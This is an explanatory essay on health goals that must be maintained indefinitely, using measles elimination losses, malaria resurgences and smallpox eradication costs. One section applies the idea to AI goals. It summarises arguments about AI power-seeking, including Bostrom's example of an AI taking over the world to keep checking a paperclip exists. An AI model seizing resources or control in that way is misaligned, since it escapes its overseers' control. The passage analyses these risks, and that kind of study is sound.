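# Ongoing maintenance goals in health and why they never terminate

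## One-off goals and goals that must be kept up

Some health goals end once people reach them, and others have to be met again every year. "Cure cancer" can be either kind of goal. It can mean finding treatments that work or making sure that nobody has cancer from now on.

The search for cancer treatments can finish. Once researchers have found a treatment that reliably clears a given cancer and recorded how to make and give it, nobody needs to find it again. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* pointed out in August 2026 that the word "cancer" covers over 200 different diseases, but the search can succeed for all of them. Keeping everyone free of cancer has no end point, because people age and their cells go on dividing and picking up mutations. If nobody has cancer on 31 December, somebody may still develop it in January, and the goal has then failed.

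Finding treatments for cancer does not by itself produce a cancer-free population. A treatment helps someone who is already ill, so a perfect cure could bring deaths from cancer to zero without changing its incidence (the number of new cases in a population over a period, usually a year). The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health says of cancer today that better treatment alone will never fully stem the burden, and that a large fall in incidence requires prevention.

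AI developers mostly use the phrase to mean discovery. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in September 2025, as quoted in Transformer, that with 10 gigawatts of computing power AI might "figure out how to cure cancer". Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, wrote in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, an August 2026 announcement with Pichai, that AI should prove its value by helping to "finally cure diseases like cancer". Hassabis also runs the drug-design company Isomorphic Labs, which says it aims to "change what it is possible to treat", a goal that a company can complete for a given disease.

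In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicts that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. This forecast is about discovery, but Amodei also expresses a hope about the lasting state of the world. He hopes that when today's children grow up, any mention of disease will sound to them as scurvy, smallpox and bubonic plague sound now. These three diseases seem remote for different reasons. Smallpox is gone. Scurvy is rare because people keep eating food that contains vitamin C. Plague still circulates among wild rodents, and doctors still treat human cases with antibiotics.

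### What makes a goal a maintenance goal

A one-off goal needs its condition to be true only once, so a single success, such as finding out how a disease spreads, settles it for good. A maintenance goal needs its condition to be true at every time from now on, so it can fail at any later time. Even after forty years of success it is not complete, and one bad week would break it. A maintenance goal can be completed only if it has an end date. For example, a country that wants no measles before 2040 can declare the job done in 2040.

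Computer scientists who design autonomous systems make the same distinction. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) contrasts transient goals, which an agent sets aside once it reaches them, with invariant goals, which it must respect continuously and never completes. Charging a battery to 80% is a transient goal, while keeping it above 80% would be an invariant one.

A maintenance goal can also be pursued reactively or proactively. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) uses the example of a robot on Mars that must keep its fuel above a threshold. A reactive robot refuels once the level has dropped too low, while a proactive robot avoids situations in which that would happen. The medical counterparts are treating cases as they appear and preventing them. Only prevention can meet a goal about incidence, because a case that is treated promptly and successfully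 is still a new case.

*What is an intelligent system?* (Molina, 2020) distinguishes maintenance goals from preferences to optimise, two things that are easy to confuse. A maintenance goal describes a condition, and an agent can check whether it holds. A preference to optimise, such as a preference for the shortest route, only ranks the options and does not specify when the agent has done enough. "Keep cancer below one new case per million people a year" is a maintenance goal, while "have as little cancer as possible" is a preference to optimise. People who say "end cancer" may mean either.

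### Control, elimination and eradication

Public health has its own terms for how far a disease has been reduced, and they differ in whether efforts against the disease must continue. The Dahlem Workshop on the eradication of infectious diseases settled on five of these terms in March 1997. The table follows Dowdle's account in *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*.

| Term | State of the disease | Must intervention continue? | Example given |
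|---|---|---|---|
| Control | New cases, existing cases, illness or deaths at a locally acceptable level | Yes, to maintain the reduction | Diarrhoeal diseases |
| Elimination of disease | No new cases of the disease in a defined area | Yes | Neonatal tetanus |
| Elimination of infections | No new infections with a specific agent in a defined area | Yes, to prevent transmission from starting again | Measles, polio |
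| Eradication | No new infections with the agent anywhere in the world, permanently | No | Smallpox |
| Extinction | The agent no longer exists in nature or in any laboratory | Nothing is left to act against | None |

All but extinction also have to result from deliberate effort. A disease that fades away by itself does not count.

Under these definitions, work against a disease ends only when nothing remains that could start it again, so reaching zero cases is not enough. A country with no cases of neonatal tetanus, an infection of newborn babies, must still vaccinate mothers and keep births clean because the bacterium persists in soil.

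Dowdle notes that the definitions of control and elimination also apply to noninfectious diseases. But eradication and extinction refer to an infectious agent, and most cancers have none. If no country recorded a new case of cancer, the world would therefore have eliminated the disease without eradicating it, and elimination by definition requires continued intervention.

Officials do not always use the words this way. In 1997 the World Health Assembly called for the "elimination of lymphatic filariasis as a public health problem". This target allows some cases, so it is closer to what the workshop called control. A year after the workshop, a conference group proposed replacing elimination with "regional eradication", but stopping still depended on whether the disease could come back. In the version that CDC, the US public health agency, published, control measures can stop once there is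 no longer a risk of importing the disease.

In *Control, elimination, eradication and re-emergence of infectious diseases* (2006), Heymann wrote that health workers, policy-makers and the politicians who fund them had misunderstood the need to continue after reaching a target. As a result, some programmes lost money or stopped altogether, and the diseases returned.

### Three questions about a thermostat

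The Dahlem definitions concern whether work must continue. They leave open how much work it is. When people call a goal endless they often run together three questions:

- Does the work ever end?
- Does the upkeep cost grow, that is, does it take more each year to keep the condition holding?
- Do extra resources always help?

A thermostat, which is Molina's example of a device with a maintenance goal, shows how the answers can differ. Suppose a house loses 200 watts of heat for every degree by which the inside is warmer than the outside. The heating power needed to hold a steady temperature is then

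power = 200 watts × (inside temperature − outside temperature).

The heater must supply 3,000 watts to keep the house at 20 degrees when it is 5 degrees outside. It must keep working because the house keeps losing heat, but the power it needs does not grow as long as the walls stay sound and the winters stay the same. A 6,000-watt heater can hold 20 degrees when it is 10 below zero outside. If the weather never gets colder than that, a 60,000-watt heater adds almost nothing except faster warming after someone leaves the door open. A thermostat can therefore run forever on limited power, and the fact that its work never ends does not mean that more power is always better.

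Changing the example slightly changes one answer but not the others. If damp ruins the insulation a little more each winter, the upkeep cost rises, but there is still an amount of heat that is enough on any given day. If the owner replaces the maintenance goal with a preference to optimise, such as keeping the temperature as close as possible to exactly 20 degrees, better sensors and finer controls will always improve the result slightly, even if the heating bill stays flat.

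One-off goals can also require a lot of resources. If someone has lost a ring in a field and must find it before dark, every additional searcher improves the odds, even though the search will be over by evening. Altman's 10 gigawatts would be a very large amount of power for a one-off goal.

The thermostat's three thousand watts is a modest rate, but over unlimited time it adds up to unlimited energy. A caretaker responsible for the house forever might therefore want to store fuel, though one with a dependable supply would have little use for a huge tank.

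### Supposing that the science is solved

These questions are hard to apply to real diseases while medicine is still short of treatments, because the cost of research obscures the cost of upkeep. So suppose that researchers understand every mechanism of disease, and that a treatment or means of prevention exists for every current disease.

This is a supposition and not a forecast. How soon AI could bring it about is a matter of dispute. Amodei thinks that more intelligence would speed up discovery at least tenfold, while Transformer stresses that cells, mice and patients take their own time: a trial that asks whether patients are still in remission after five years lasts five years. The dispute is about when discovery ends. What people would have to do afterwards is a separate matter, and three kinds of work remain:

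- delivery, which means getting prevention and treatment to each person who needs them, including everyone born since last year;
- monitoring, which means finding out where the condition has failed or is about to fail;
- response, which means acting on what monitoring finds, quickly enough to matter.

Better knowledge does not remove the need for any of this work, but it can reduce it. A vaccine that lasts a lifetime, for example, takes less work to deliver than one that fades in a year. Amodei names widespread access to the new technologies as a challenge that would remain, but he is fairly optimistic, judging that medical products usually do reach use once developed. That judgment is about getting a product into use, whereas the failures that Heymann described came later, after programmes had reached their targets with tools that everybody already had.

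The supposition covers only the diseases that exist now. A new pathogen could require a treatment that nobody has designed, which would reopen some of the research. Otherwise, spending on laboratories, trials and computing power for discovery would end, and the remaining costs would mainly be for clinics, supply chains, tests and staff.

### Why this matters for judging an AI's goal

Writers on AI safety use "cure cancer" as a test case. *Drexler on AI Risk*, a review of a book-length paper by Eric Drexler, considers an AI that receives this instruction and carries it out with no further human involvement. The AI might misjudge what people would accept and offer them, say, cryonic suspension. Drexler proposes that people, with AI help, split the instruction into narrower goals they can check. That guards against strange solutions, but a narrow goal can still be a maintenance goal. For example,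 "screen everyone in this county every year" has no end.

Another worry is that an AI's goal may be ambitious, meaning it gives the AI reason to want resources or influence on a large scale or without limit. The general argument is that nearly any goal does this to some extent. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats resources, information and cognitive enhancement as ways of increasing an agent's power to achieve its goals. But a goal that needs work forever does not necessarily give an AI a use for ever more resources. A thermostat, for example, never finishes regulating the temperature, yet it does not need more and more resources to do so.

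One condition for an AI to seek power, according to a 2025 essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, is a long enough time horizon. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to seize extra computers and use them. Another consideration is what Carlsmith calls ambition, or how much the AI values the power it would end up with. This has to be weighed against how satisfied the AI would be without making the attempt, how much it dislikes the steps involved, and how bad failure would be. An instruction to keep cancer incidence at zero forever gives the AI a long time horizon, but it creates ambition only to the extent that more power would lower incidence, or make a lapse less likely, compared with what the AI could manage anyway.

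Even modest goals can cause trouble when more resources would make a lapse slightly less likely. Carlsmith's earlier *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* discusses an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI told to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. Carlsmith finds the example silly but instructive, because so small a gain in certainty could motivate a takeover only if the AI had almost nothing to lose by it. An AI that already held cancer incidence at zero would similarly have little to gain from more resources except a better chance of keeping it there next year.

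## Why diseases return when control stops

The science of measles is nearly solved. Doctors know what causes the disease and how it spreads, and they have had vaccines against it since 1963. Two doses are about 97% effective at preventing infection. Yet in November 2026 the United States lost the measles elimination status it had held since 2000. The vaccine still worked, but about 97% of the year's cases were in people who were unvaccinated or whose vaccination status was unknown, according to official figures in Xinhua's *U.S. reports nearly 7,000 measles cases in 2026* (2026).

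### Births, travel and the reproduction number

An outbreak grows if each case infects, on average, more than one other person. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number. Its value in a population where nobody is immune is the basic reproduction number, or R0. For measles R0 is about 12 to 18, according to Michaud's *Measles Elimination Status* (2026), a policy analysis from the US health research organisation KFF. In a real population many of the people a patient meets are already immune, so the effective number is lower:

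effective number = basic number × susceptible share

If R0 is 12 and a quarter of the population is susceptible, each case infects three others and the outbreak grows. If only one person in twenty is susceptible, each case infects 0.6 others and the outbreak dies out. The effective number is exactly one when the susceptible share is 1/R0, so the share of people who must be immune to stop an outbreak from growing is

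immunity threshold = 1 − 1/R0.

This comes to 91.7% when R0 is 12 and 94.4% when it is 18.

A population above the threshold will not stay there by itself. Newborns have no lasting immunity, while most of the older people who die are immune. Protection against some diseases, such as whooping cough, also fades, so adults become susceptible again. Immunity to measles usually lasts, so births are the main source of new susceptible people.

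In a hypothetical country of 10 million people with 120,000 births a year, 5% of people are susceptible to measles and R0 is 12, so the effective reproduction number is 0.6. If the country stops vaccinating, births add about 1.2 percentage points to the susceptible share each year, and the effective reproduction number passes one during the third year. Until a traveller brings the virus in, the country will report no measles, and the decision to stop will appear to save money.

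CDC (2026) reports that measles enters the United States every year, usually with unvaccinated residents who caught it abroad. This also happened while the country was free of endemic measles, meaning measles that spreads continuously within it. Michaud writes that about 40% of US cases between 2001 and 2011 were imported. There were 64 outbreaks in that period, with a median of six cases each. Elimination meant that each chain of infection soon ended because the virus ran out of people to infect, even though travellers kept bringing it in.

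### A small fall in vaccination

Among US children who entered kindergarten in the 2019–2020 school year, 95.2% had received two doses of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine (MMR). Six years later the share was 92.4%, Michaud reports. Coverage fell by less than three percentage points, but the share of children still susceptible, on which the reproduction number depends, rose by more than a third.

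Suppose the whole population has the same coverage as these children, 95.2%, the vaccine protects 97% of those who get it, and everyone else is susceptible. The susceptible share is then 1 − 0.952 × 0.97, or about 7.7%. Multiplying this by an R0 of 12 gives an effective number of 0.92. The table repeats the calculation for other values.

| Two-dose coverage | Susceptible share | Effective number if R0 is 12 | Effective number if R0 is 18 |
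|---|---|---|---|
| 92.4% | 10.4% | 1.24 | 1.87 |
| 95.2% | 7.7% | 0.92 | 1.38 |
| 100% | 3.0% | 0.36 | 0.54 |

If R0 is 12, the fall in coverage raises the average number of people each case infects from just below one to well above one. At the old coverage, an outbreak that starts with 100 cases would shrink to about 43 cases per round after ten rounds of infection. At the new coverage, it would grow to about 890, ignoring the people who become immune along the way.

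This is a simplification, and the last column shows how much the result depends on R0. With an R0 of 18, both the old and the new coverage leave the effective number above one, so by this calculation measles should have been able to spread freely in 2019, when the country still had its elimination status. Kindergarten coverage is also a poor measure of the whole population's immunity. Many older people are immune because they had measles as children, most babies under a year old are too young for the vaccine, and one dose is 93% effective, so a child who has had only one is not fully susceptible.

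The formula also assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, but unvaccinated people often live near each other, and a national average doesn't show this. Michaud gives kindergarten coverage of 98.9% in West Virginia and 75.2% in Idaho. With an R0 of 12, the same calculation gives an effective reproduction number of about 0.5 for West Virginia and 3.2 for Idaho. A country can therefore be above the threshold on average and still have large outbreaks.

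### Four countries lose their elimination status

The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), the World Health Organization's regional office for the Americas, decides whether countries there have eliminated measles. Under the criteria in PAHO's *Measles and Rubella Elimination Regional Monitoring and Re-Verification Commission*, a country loses its elimination status when one strain of the virus has spread continuously within it for 12 months or more.

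Canada was the first of the four countries to lose its measles elimination status. Its outbreak began in New Brunswick in October 2024 and spread across the country, and PAHO (2025) announced the loss on 10 November 2025. The Americas lost their status as a region the same day. The United States, Mexico and Bolivia lost theirs on 17 November 2026. At the briefing, PAHO's director, Jarbas Barbosa, said that elimination is "not a trophy that is won once and placed on a shelf" (Inquisitr, *PAHO strips US, Mexico and Bolivia of measles elimination status*, 2026).

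The next table shows the cases and deaths that PAHO counted for 2025 in its February 2026 alert and for the first 20 weeks of 2026 in its May 2026 alert.

| Country | Status lost | Cases in 2025 | Deaths in 2025 | Cases, first 20 weeks of 2026 | Deaths, first 20 weeks of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | November 2025 | 5,436 | 2 | 1,018 | 0 |
| Mexico | November 2026 | 6,428 | 24 | 10,920 | 13 |
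| United States | November 2026 | 2,242 | 3 | 1,952 | 0 |
| Bolivia | November 2026 | 597 | 0 | 70 | 0 |

Measles killed 29 people in the Americas in 2025, 22 of them from Indigenous populations. By 13 November 2026, PAHO had confirmed 58,213 cases and 82 deaths in the region, according to 7 News Belize's *PAHO Revokes Measles-Elimination Status for US, Mexico, and Bolivia Amid Regional Surge* (2026).

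A country's status depends on how long a chain of infection lasts, not on the number of cases. Bolivia lost its status with fewer than 700 cases in the periods the table covers. Guatemala had almost 33,000 cases in about six months of 2026 and did not lose its status. It had reported only one case in 2025, so its outbreak had not yet lasted a year.

Published figures for US measles cases conflict. Michaud gives 5,412 cases from January 2025 to 13 November 2026, while Contagion Live's *It's Official* (2026) gives the same number for 2026 alone. CDC's figures support the second reading. CDC recorded 2,289 cases in 2025, so if 5,412 covered both years, only 3,123 cases would belong to 2026. But CDC's count for 2026 had reached 6,039 by 24 November, according to Parkinson's *Measles Update* (2026), so it would have had to almost double between 13 and 24 November. The total for both years by mid-November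 was therefore 7,701 cases.

By 3 December the measles count for 2026 was 6,943, the highest for any year since 1991, and 775 patients had been hospitalized. CDC listed 12 deaths, and state health departments listed at least 15. Parkinson reports that officials are still working out a standard definition of a measles death.

### Why measles spread again in the United States

Measles cases increased because of spread inside the country, not because travellers brought in more infections. Michaud puts the imported share at about 10% in 2025 (roughly 230 cases) and 4% in 2026 up to mid-November (roughly 215 cases). Imported cases stayed about level while total cases more than doubled.

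The same shares give a rough estimate of the effective reproduction number. Everyone who catches measles inside the country catches it from another case, so dividing local infections by all cases gives roughly the number of people each case infects. The result is 0.6 for 2001–2011, 0.90 for 2025 and 0.96 for 2026. The 2026 estimate is probably somewhat low because people who fell ill in November had not had time to infect others, although any imported cases that officials missed would raise it. With a reproduction number of 0.6, one imported case leads to an average total of 2.5 cases, including itself, compared with 25 at 0.96.

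These estimates are lower than the 1.24 in the simple calculation, partly because health departments respond to outbreaks, which can push the number back down. In late 2018 travellers started a large outbreak in close-knit communities in and around New York City where few people had been vaccinated. Officials ordered vaccinations, fined parents who refused, closed some schools and kept unvaccinated children out of others. Clinics in the affected areas gave 60,000 MMR doses within a few months, and transmission ended by August 2019, in time for the country to keep its status. Michaud finds little evidence that Texas, New Mexico or South Carolina took comparable measures in 2025.

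Michaud also points to falling trust in health authorities and mixed messages from federal officials. In 2025, almost 20% of adults thought it was probably or definitely true that the measles vaccine is more dangerous than measles. In January 2026, Ralph Abraham, then CDC's deputy director, called the outbreaks "just the cost of doing business" and said communities that choose not to vaccinate are exercising their personal freedom. By the Dahlem workshop's definitions, that amounts to settling for control instead of elimination. CDC's current director, Erica Schwartz, recommends the vaccine and has committed the agency to regaining elimination status.

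Funding cuts are another suspected cause. The federal government has recently supplied more than half of the budgets of state and local health departments, which do most of the work against measles, and it reduced that support in 2025 and 2026. The cuts may have slowed the response to outbreaks, but Michaud notes that there are no figures on response times to test this. In October 2026 CDC offered health departments $100 million for the measles response. The cuts cannot explain much of the fall in vaccination, because most children who started kindergarten in 2025 were due their first dose around 2021, when coverage was already falling.

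Low vaccination was also the main problem in the rest of the region. In 2024, average second-dose coverage across the Americas was only 79%, and just one country in five reached 95%. PAHO still declared the region free of endemic measles for the second time that year. An R0 of 12 and coverage of 79% would give an effective reproduction number of 2.8, so the region's success in 2024 is further evidence that the simple formula omits a good deal. Timing may also have mattered, because a population can stay below the immunity threshold for some time before an imported case reaches the people who are most exposed.

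Countries can regain measles elimination status with the vaccine they already had. They must show that they have had no endemic transmission for at least 12 months and submit a plan to PAHO. Venezuela lost its status in 2018 and regained it in 2023. Brazil lost its status in 2019, recorded its last endemic case in June 2022 and regained the status in November 2024. In November 2026, Barbosa said Canada had interrupted the outbreak that led to the loss of its status.

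Measles deaths have fallen worldwide even as several countries that had eliminated the disease have let it return. About 72,000 people died of measles in 2025, the lowest number on record and 91% fewer than in 2000, according to WHO's *Historic low in measles deaths, but immunization gaps threaten progress* (2026). WHO attributes the fall to the vaccination of more children.

### What happened when malaria programmes weakened

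Measles is fairly easy to keep down because two doses of vaccine protect most people for life. Malaria control has relied heavily on spraying houses with insecticide, which has to be repeated. Spraying reduces the number of people each case infects, but it does not change the climate, the local mosquito species or the poverty that make a place suitable for malaria. When the spraying stops, the disease tends to return to the level those conditions allow. During a project in Garki, Nigeria, the share of people infected fell below 5%, then went back to about 50% after the project ended.

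A systematic review found reports of 75 malaria resurgences in 61 countries between the 1930s and the 2000s. The reviewers defined a resurgence as a rising trend in malaria after control efforts had suppressed it, and they excluded increases that lasted only one season. In August 2011 they searched four sets of databases for reports in English, French and Spanish. They screened 927 records, and 208 reports met their criteria.

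Two reviewers independently sorted the causes suggested in the reports, and a resurgence could have more than one. Weaker control programmes were a suggested cause of 68 of the 75 resurgences (91%). Conditions more favourable to transmission, such as migration, new irrigation or warmer weather, were suggested for 44 (59%), and resistance of mosquitoes to insecticides or of parasites to drugs for 24 (32%). Most of the resurgences were therefore attributed at least partly to a failure to keep using tools that still worked.

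Lack of money was the most common reason for a weaker programme, contributing to just over half of the 68 cases. In India, one of the largest examples, malaria fell from an estimated 100 million cases a year in the early 20th century to about 100,000 in 1965. The US aid agency USAID had supplied the insecticide DDT for the campaign. When that commitment ended, India could not make or buy enough to replace it, and its supply fell more than 30% short in 1965–66. By 1976 the country had 6 million cases.

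Some governments and donors stopped disease control because it had succeeded, treating a maintenance goal as if it were a one-off goal. Sri Lanka reduced malaria cases from 2.8 million in 1946 to 17 in 1963, 11 of them from abroad. It then ended spraying, as WHO then advised for areas where transmission seemed to have stopped. Surveillance was weak and people were moving around the country for mining and farming, and in 1969 there were 538,000 cases. In Swaziland, malaria had declined so far by the 1950s that people no longer saw it as a public health problem. The control programme shrank from 36 staff to seven by the end of the 1960s, and epidemics with thousands of cases followed.

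The better a malaria programme works, the less malaria people see, and the harder it becomes to justify the budget. The reviewers call this an "out of sight, out of mind" paradox. Vaccination has the same problem, since parents who have never seen a child with measles may worry more about the vaccine than about the disease.

The 91% figure is less reliable than it looks because the reviewers recorded the causes given in each report without testing whether they were right. Of the 273 causes suggested, only 45 came with a detailed analysis, and a smaller majority of those, 27 (60%), concerned weaker programmes. The people who wrote the reports may also have had reasons to prefer one explanation, and those who work for a national malaria programme may be slow to blame it.

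The review also started from cases where malaria had returned, so it cannot show how often malaria stayed away after a programme weakened. A separate count found 50 programmes that had eliminated malaria, most of them during the global eradication campaign that ended in 1969. Only four of these appear among the review's resurgences. Some of the others, such as Taiwan's, had depended on foreign aid and operated in conditions that suited malaria well. So a resurgence is not inevitable if the work continues, even in places with a high potential for transmission. The need for the work may also decline in some places, because several decades of economic development and better health services can make a place so unsuitable for malaria that it no longer needs special measures.

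### How much work there is each year

Fully vaccinating each year group of US children against measles would take about 7.4 million doses a year. The 7.6% of kindergartners without full vaccination are about 280,000 children, so a full year group has about 3.7 million, and each child needs two doses. Returning to 2019–2020 coverage would mean reaching roughly 100,000 more children in each year group, plus a single catch-up effort for the older children whom clinics have missed since then.

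The number of measles vaccine doses a country needs each year depends on how many children are born, so it would need about as many in the fiftieth year of elimination as in the first, provided that births stay level and the vaccine keeps working. If every child received both doses, the effective reproduction number would be 0.36 with an R0 of 12 and 0.54 with an R0 of 18. In either case an imported case would soon stop spreading, and further doses would protect no one else.

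The cost of surveillance and response is less predictable because it depends on what happens abroad. Countries had reported 344,136 measles cases to WHO in 2026 by mid-November, and every large outbreak elsewhere makes it more likely that a traveller will bring the virus home. But this cost is limited too, because when nearly everyone is immune, most imported cases infect few people or none, and health workers have few contacts to trace.

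Even a limited cost can be more than a community can pay. In the highlands of western Kenya, three rounds of spraying with WHO support reduced the share of people with malaria to 2% or less. In 1957 the local government became responsible for the cost, which was as large as the district's entire health budget. The local government ended the programme, and by 1959 malaria had increased strikingly. Costs can also grow, for instance when mosquitoes become resistant to DDT and a programme has to switch to a more expensive insecticide.

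Control can also weaken where there is enough money. The United States can afford 7.4 million doses a year, but in many places too few parents consent to vaccination. A larger supply of vaccine will not change their minds, though more staff and better outreach may persuade some of them.

Barbosa said in 2025 that the Americas will face the risk of measles returning until the disease is eliminated worldwide. Each country has to keep vaccinating the children born each year, and only global eradication could end that work.

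## When eradication ends the work, and what remains afterwards

The eradication of smallpox shows that work on a maintenance goal can end. In 1967 the disease infected 10 to 15 million people and killed 1.5 to 2 million a year. Today nobody catches it, and countries no longer routinely vaccinate children against it. Governments paid for one campaign, which took a little over ten years, and have saved the cost of routine vaccination ever since.

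### How the smallpox campaign finished

At the World Health Assembly in 1959, WHO's member states adopted a Soviet proposal to eradicate smallpox but provided very little money. Spending in the first half of the 1960s was about $0.5 million a year, according to the Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox*. The early plan relied on mass vaccination. Some Indian districts reached 90% coverage and still had outbreaks, because vaccinators with quotas to fill repeatedly vaccinated the same schoolchildren and missed children who were not at school. Health services reported only about one case in 100, so nobody could tell where the programme was failing.

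A better-funded campaign began in January 1967. Vaccinators received a two-pronged needle that cost half a cent, made a vial of vaccine go four times as far and took 15 minutes to learn to use. Over time the teams relied less on mass vaccination and more on searching villages, markets and houses for cases, isolating the patients and vaccinating everyone nearby. This worked because smallpox had a distinctive rash and spread slowly, since people became infectious at about the time they became too ill to leave their beds. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. Teams kept searching for two more years, and the Assembly declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980.

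The smallpox eradication campaign cost about $23 million a year between 1967 and 1979, or $298 million in all. International donors paid $98 million and the countries that still had the disease paid $200 million.

Staying free of smallpox was expensive even for countries that had eliminated it. The United States had no smallpox in 1968, yet protecting itself cost about $150 million that year, according to figures in Miller, Barrett and Henderson's *Control and Eradication*. That was about half the cost of the entire global eradication campaign. Vaccinations accounted for $92.8 million, working time lost to vaccination and its side effects for $41.7 million, and checks and delays at ports for $14.5 million. Complications of the vaccine also killed nine people.

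The Center for Global Development cites an estimate that the United States recovers everything it contributed to smallpox eradication every 26 days. If it had paid the whole international share of $98 million, it would have recovered the money in about eight months at the 1968 rate of saving.

### Comparing eradication with permanent control

Eradication is an investment: people pay once and then save money every year. Under permanent control, each year brings the cost of control (mainly vaccination) and the damage from the cases that still occur. After eradication, only some upkeep remains. The yearly saving is therefore

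saving = yearly control cost + yearly damage − yearly upkeep afterwards.

Economists count future savings for less than present ones. With a discount rate r, a saving one year from now is worth saving ÷ (1 + r) today, a saving two years from now is worth saving ÷ (1 + r)², and so on. This endless series adds up to saving ÷ r, so eradication is worthwhile when

one-off cost < (yearly control cost + yearly damage − yearly upkeep afterwards) ÷ r.

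The one-off cost here is the extra cost of eradication, over and above what countries would have spent on control anyway.

In the late 1960s, smallpox control cost the industrialised countries about $350 million a year, and the disease cost developing countries at least $1 billion a year. If r is 3% and upkeep is set to zero for now, the right-hand side is $1.35 billion ÷ 0.03, or $45 billion. In *Eradication versus control*, Barrett divided this by roughly $100 million of international funding to get a benefit–cost ratio of about 450 to 1. Dividing by the full $298 million, which includes the $200 million spent by the countries with smallpox, gives 151 to 1. The true ratio lies between the two if those countries would have spent some of their $200 million on control anyway.

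The damage figure is the weakest part of this calculation. It scales up an estimate for India of $722 million a year to all developing countries. Another estimate for India is about $150 million, and a third is lower still. If $150 million is right and scales in the same way, the ratio falls to about 64 to 1. Even with no damage counted, the $350 million that industrialised countries saved each year would give 39 to 1. The formula also assumes that the savings start immediately. A 12-year delay, at a discount rate of 3%, would reduce their value by about 30%. Neither correction comes close to reversing the result.

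Barrett and Hoel (2007), in *Optimal Disease Eradication*, asked how much the world should vaccinate against a disease that it could eradicate. They found that the best policy is either a low vaccination rate or eradication, and never a high vaccination rate. Under special conditions, the best policy is either to eradicate the disease or not to vaccinate at all.

Stopping just short of zero cases means paying nearly all the costs of eradication every year without ever receiving the savings. Suppose the world spends $500 million a year to hold a disease at a few hundred cases, and an extra $200 million a year for ten years would eradicate it. The extra effort would cost at most $2 billion, while ending the $500 million in yearly spending would be worth $12.4 billion today, even after the ten-year wait. If control is light, reaching zero requires much more extra work and saves less vaccination,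 so a modest programme may be the better choice.

The result applies to the whole world and assumes that eradication is feasible. A single country cannot eradicate a disease by itself, so the United States may be right to vaccinate nearly every child against measles year after year. But if the world could eradicate a disease and instead maintains very high vaccination forever, the work never ends because of how countries have behaved, not because of the disease.

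### Why countries may fail to finish

Any country where a disease persists can prevent its eradication. In 2003 and 2004, local leaders in the Nigerian state of Kano claimed that polio vaccine contained the AIDS virus and drugs that cause sterility, and withdrew from national vaccination days. Polio then spread to nine countries that had been free of it, and health workers had to run special campaigns across an area with more than 300 million people. By then, the world had spent over $3 billion trying to eradicate polio.

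Whether a country eliminates a disease can also depend on what it expects other countries to do. Barrett distinguishes four situations, which the table describes for countries that all face the same costs and benefits.

| Situation | Does elimination pay a country while others still have the disease? | Does it pay once all others are free of it? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eradication costs the world more than it saves | No | No | Control |
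| Elimination brings each country very large benefits | Yes | Yes | Eradication without any agreement |
| Coordination game | No | Yes | Eradication if each country trusts the others to finish, otherwise control |
| Prisoner's dilemma | No | No, although the world as a whole would gain | The disease survives unless someone can enforce elimination |

The prisoner's dilemma arises because the last country to eliminate a disease receives only a small part of the savings. Suppose elimination would cost that country $200 million and save it $5 million a year. At a discount rate of 3%, those savings are worth $167 million today, so the country is better off leaving the disease in place, even if everyone else would save $1 billion a year. WHO can recommend elimination but cannot compel it. Barrett concluded in *Global Disease Eradication* that coordination will not always be enough, and that eradication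 generally needs strong international institutions.

Other countries can solve the problem by paying. Eradicating smallpox was worth about $5 billion to the United States alone, 50 times the entire international cost, so the country had good reason to finance the campaign by itself. Yet the campaign was short of money throughout and met its needs only after other countries, especially Sweden, contributed more. Barrett suggests that the United States may have hoped others would pay and thought it fair that they should, and that the savings were spread so thinly among its citizens that no group lobbied for them.

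India had a strong incentive to eliminate smallpox and tried to do so on its own after 1959, but it lacked the organisation and an effective strategy. Technical help mattered as well as money for countries in that position.

### What smallpox still requires

Some work remains after eradication. Miller and colleagues' definition of eradication includes absolute containment of any remaining source of infection, and containment is a maintenance goal because a single escape would end it. The last people known to have caught smallpox fell ill in 1978 in Birmingham, England, where a university laboratory was working with the virus.

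Two laboratories now officially hold live variola virus, which causes smallpox. One is at CDC in Atlanta and the other at VECTOR, a Russian state research centre near Novosibirsk. WHO inspects them every two years. It inspected the Atlanta laboratory from 27 April to 1 May 2026 and reported nothing that needed immediate correction, but it identified areas to strengthen and asked for an action plan.

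A WHO committee oversees all research with the live smallpox virus. It advised keeping the stocks for work on smallpox and mpox, a related disease, and the World Health Assembly agreed in 2024. The Assembly plans to review the matter by 2029, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

The research continues because medicines and vaccines for a disease that nobody has are hard to test. Developers mostly use related viruses in animals, then check some results against variola itself. The National Academies' *Future State of Smallpox Medical Countermeasures* (2024) describes CDC's work between 2020 and 2023 on sequencing 40 variola samples, improving diagnostic tests and screening antibodies. VECTOR completed tests of a new vaccine, which Russia licensed in 2022.

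Governments also keep reserves. The US stockpile contains three kinds of smallpox vaccine, two antiviral drugs and a drug for vaccine complications. Still, the National Academies found that some products have serious side effects, few manufacturers can make them, and doctors have no bedside test. CIDRAP News' *National Academies report says US not ready for intentional, accidental smallpox outbreak* quotes the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, who thinks other countries, particularly North Korea, may hold the virus.

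Destroying the two official stocks of variola, the virus that causes smallpox, would not remove the need for reserves. In 2017 a biotechnology company announced that a Canadian scientist had made horsepox, a related virus, from scratch. The National Academies warn that advances in genetics could allow someone to re-create variola too.

The yearly cost of this upkeep is hard to add up because it falls on laboratory, health and defence budgets in several countries. Under the formula, with a one-off cost of $298 million and a discount rate of 3%, eradication remains worthwhile as long as upkeep is below about $1.34 billion a year at late-1960s prices. US consumer prices have risen more than ninefold since then, so the ceiling today is more than $12 billion a year. For the United States alone, upkeep would have to exceed about $1.4 billion a year to match what smallpox prevention cost the country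 in 1968. Miller and colleagues considered the stockpiles that governments had begun to build against terrorism and judged that eradication was still economically favourable.

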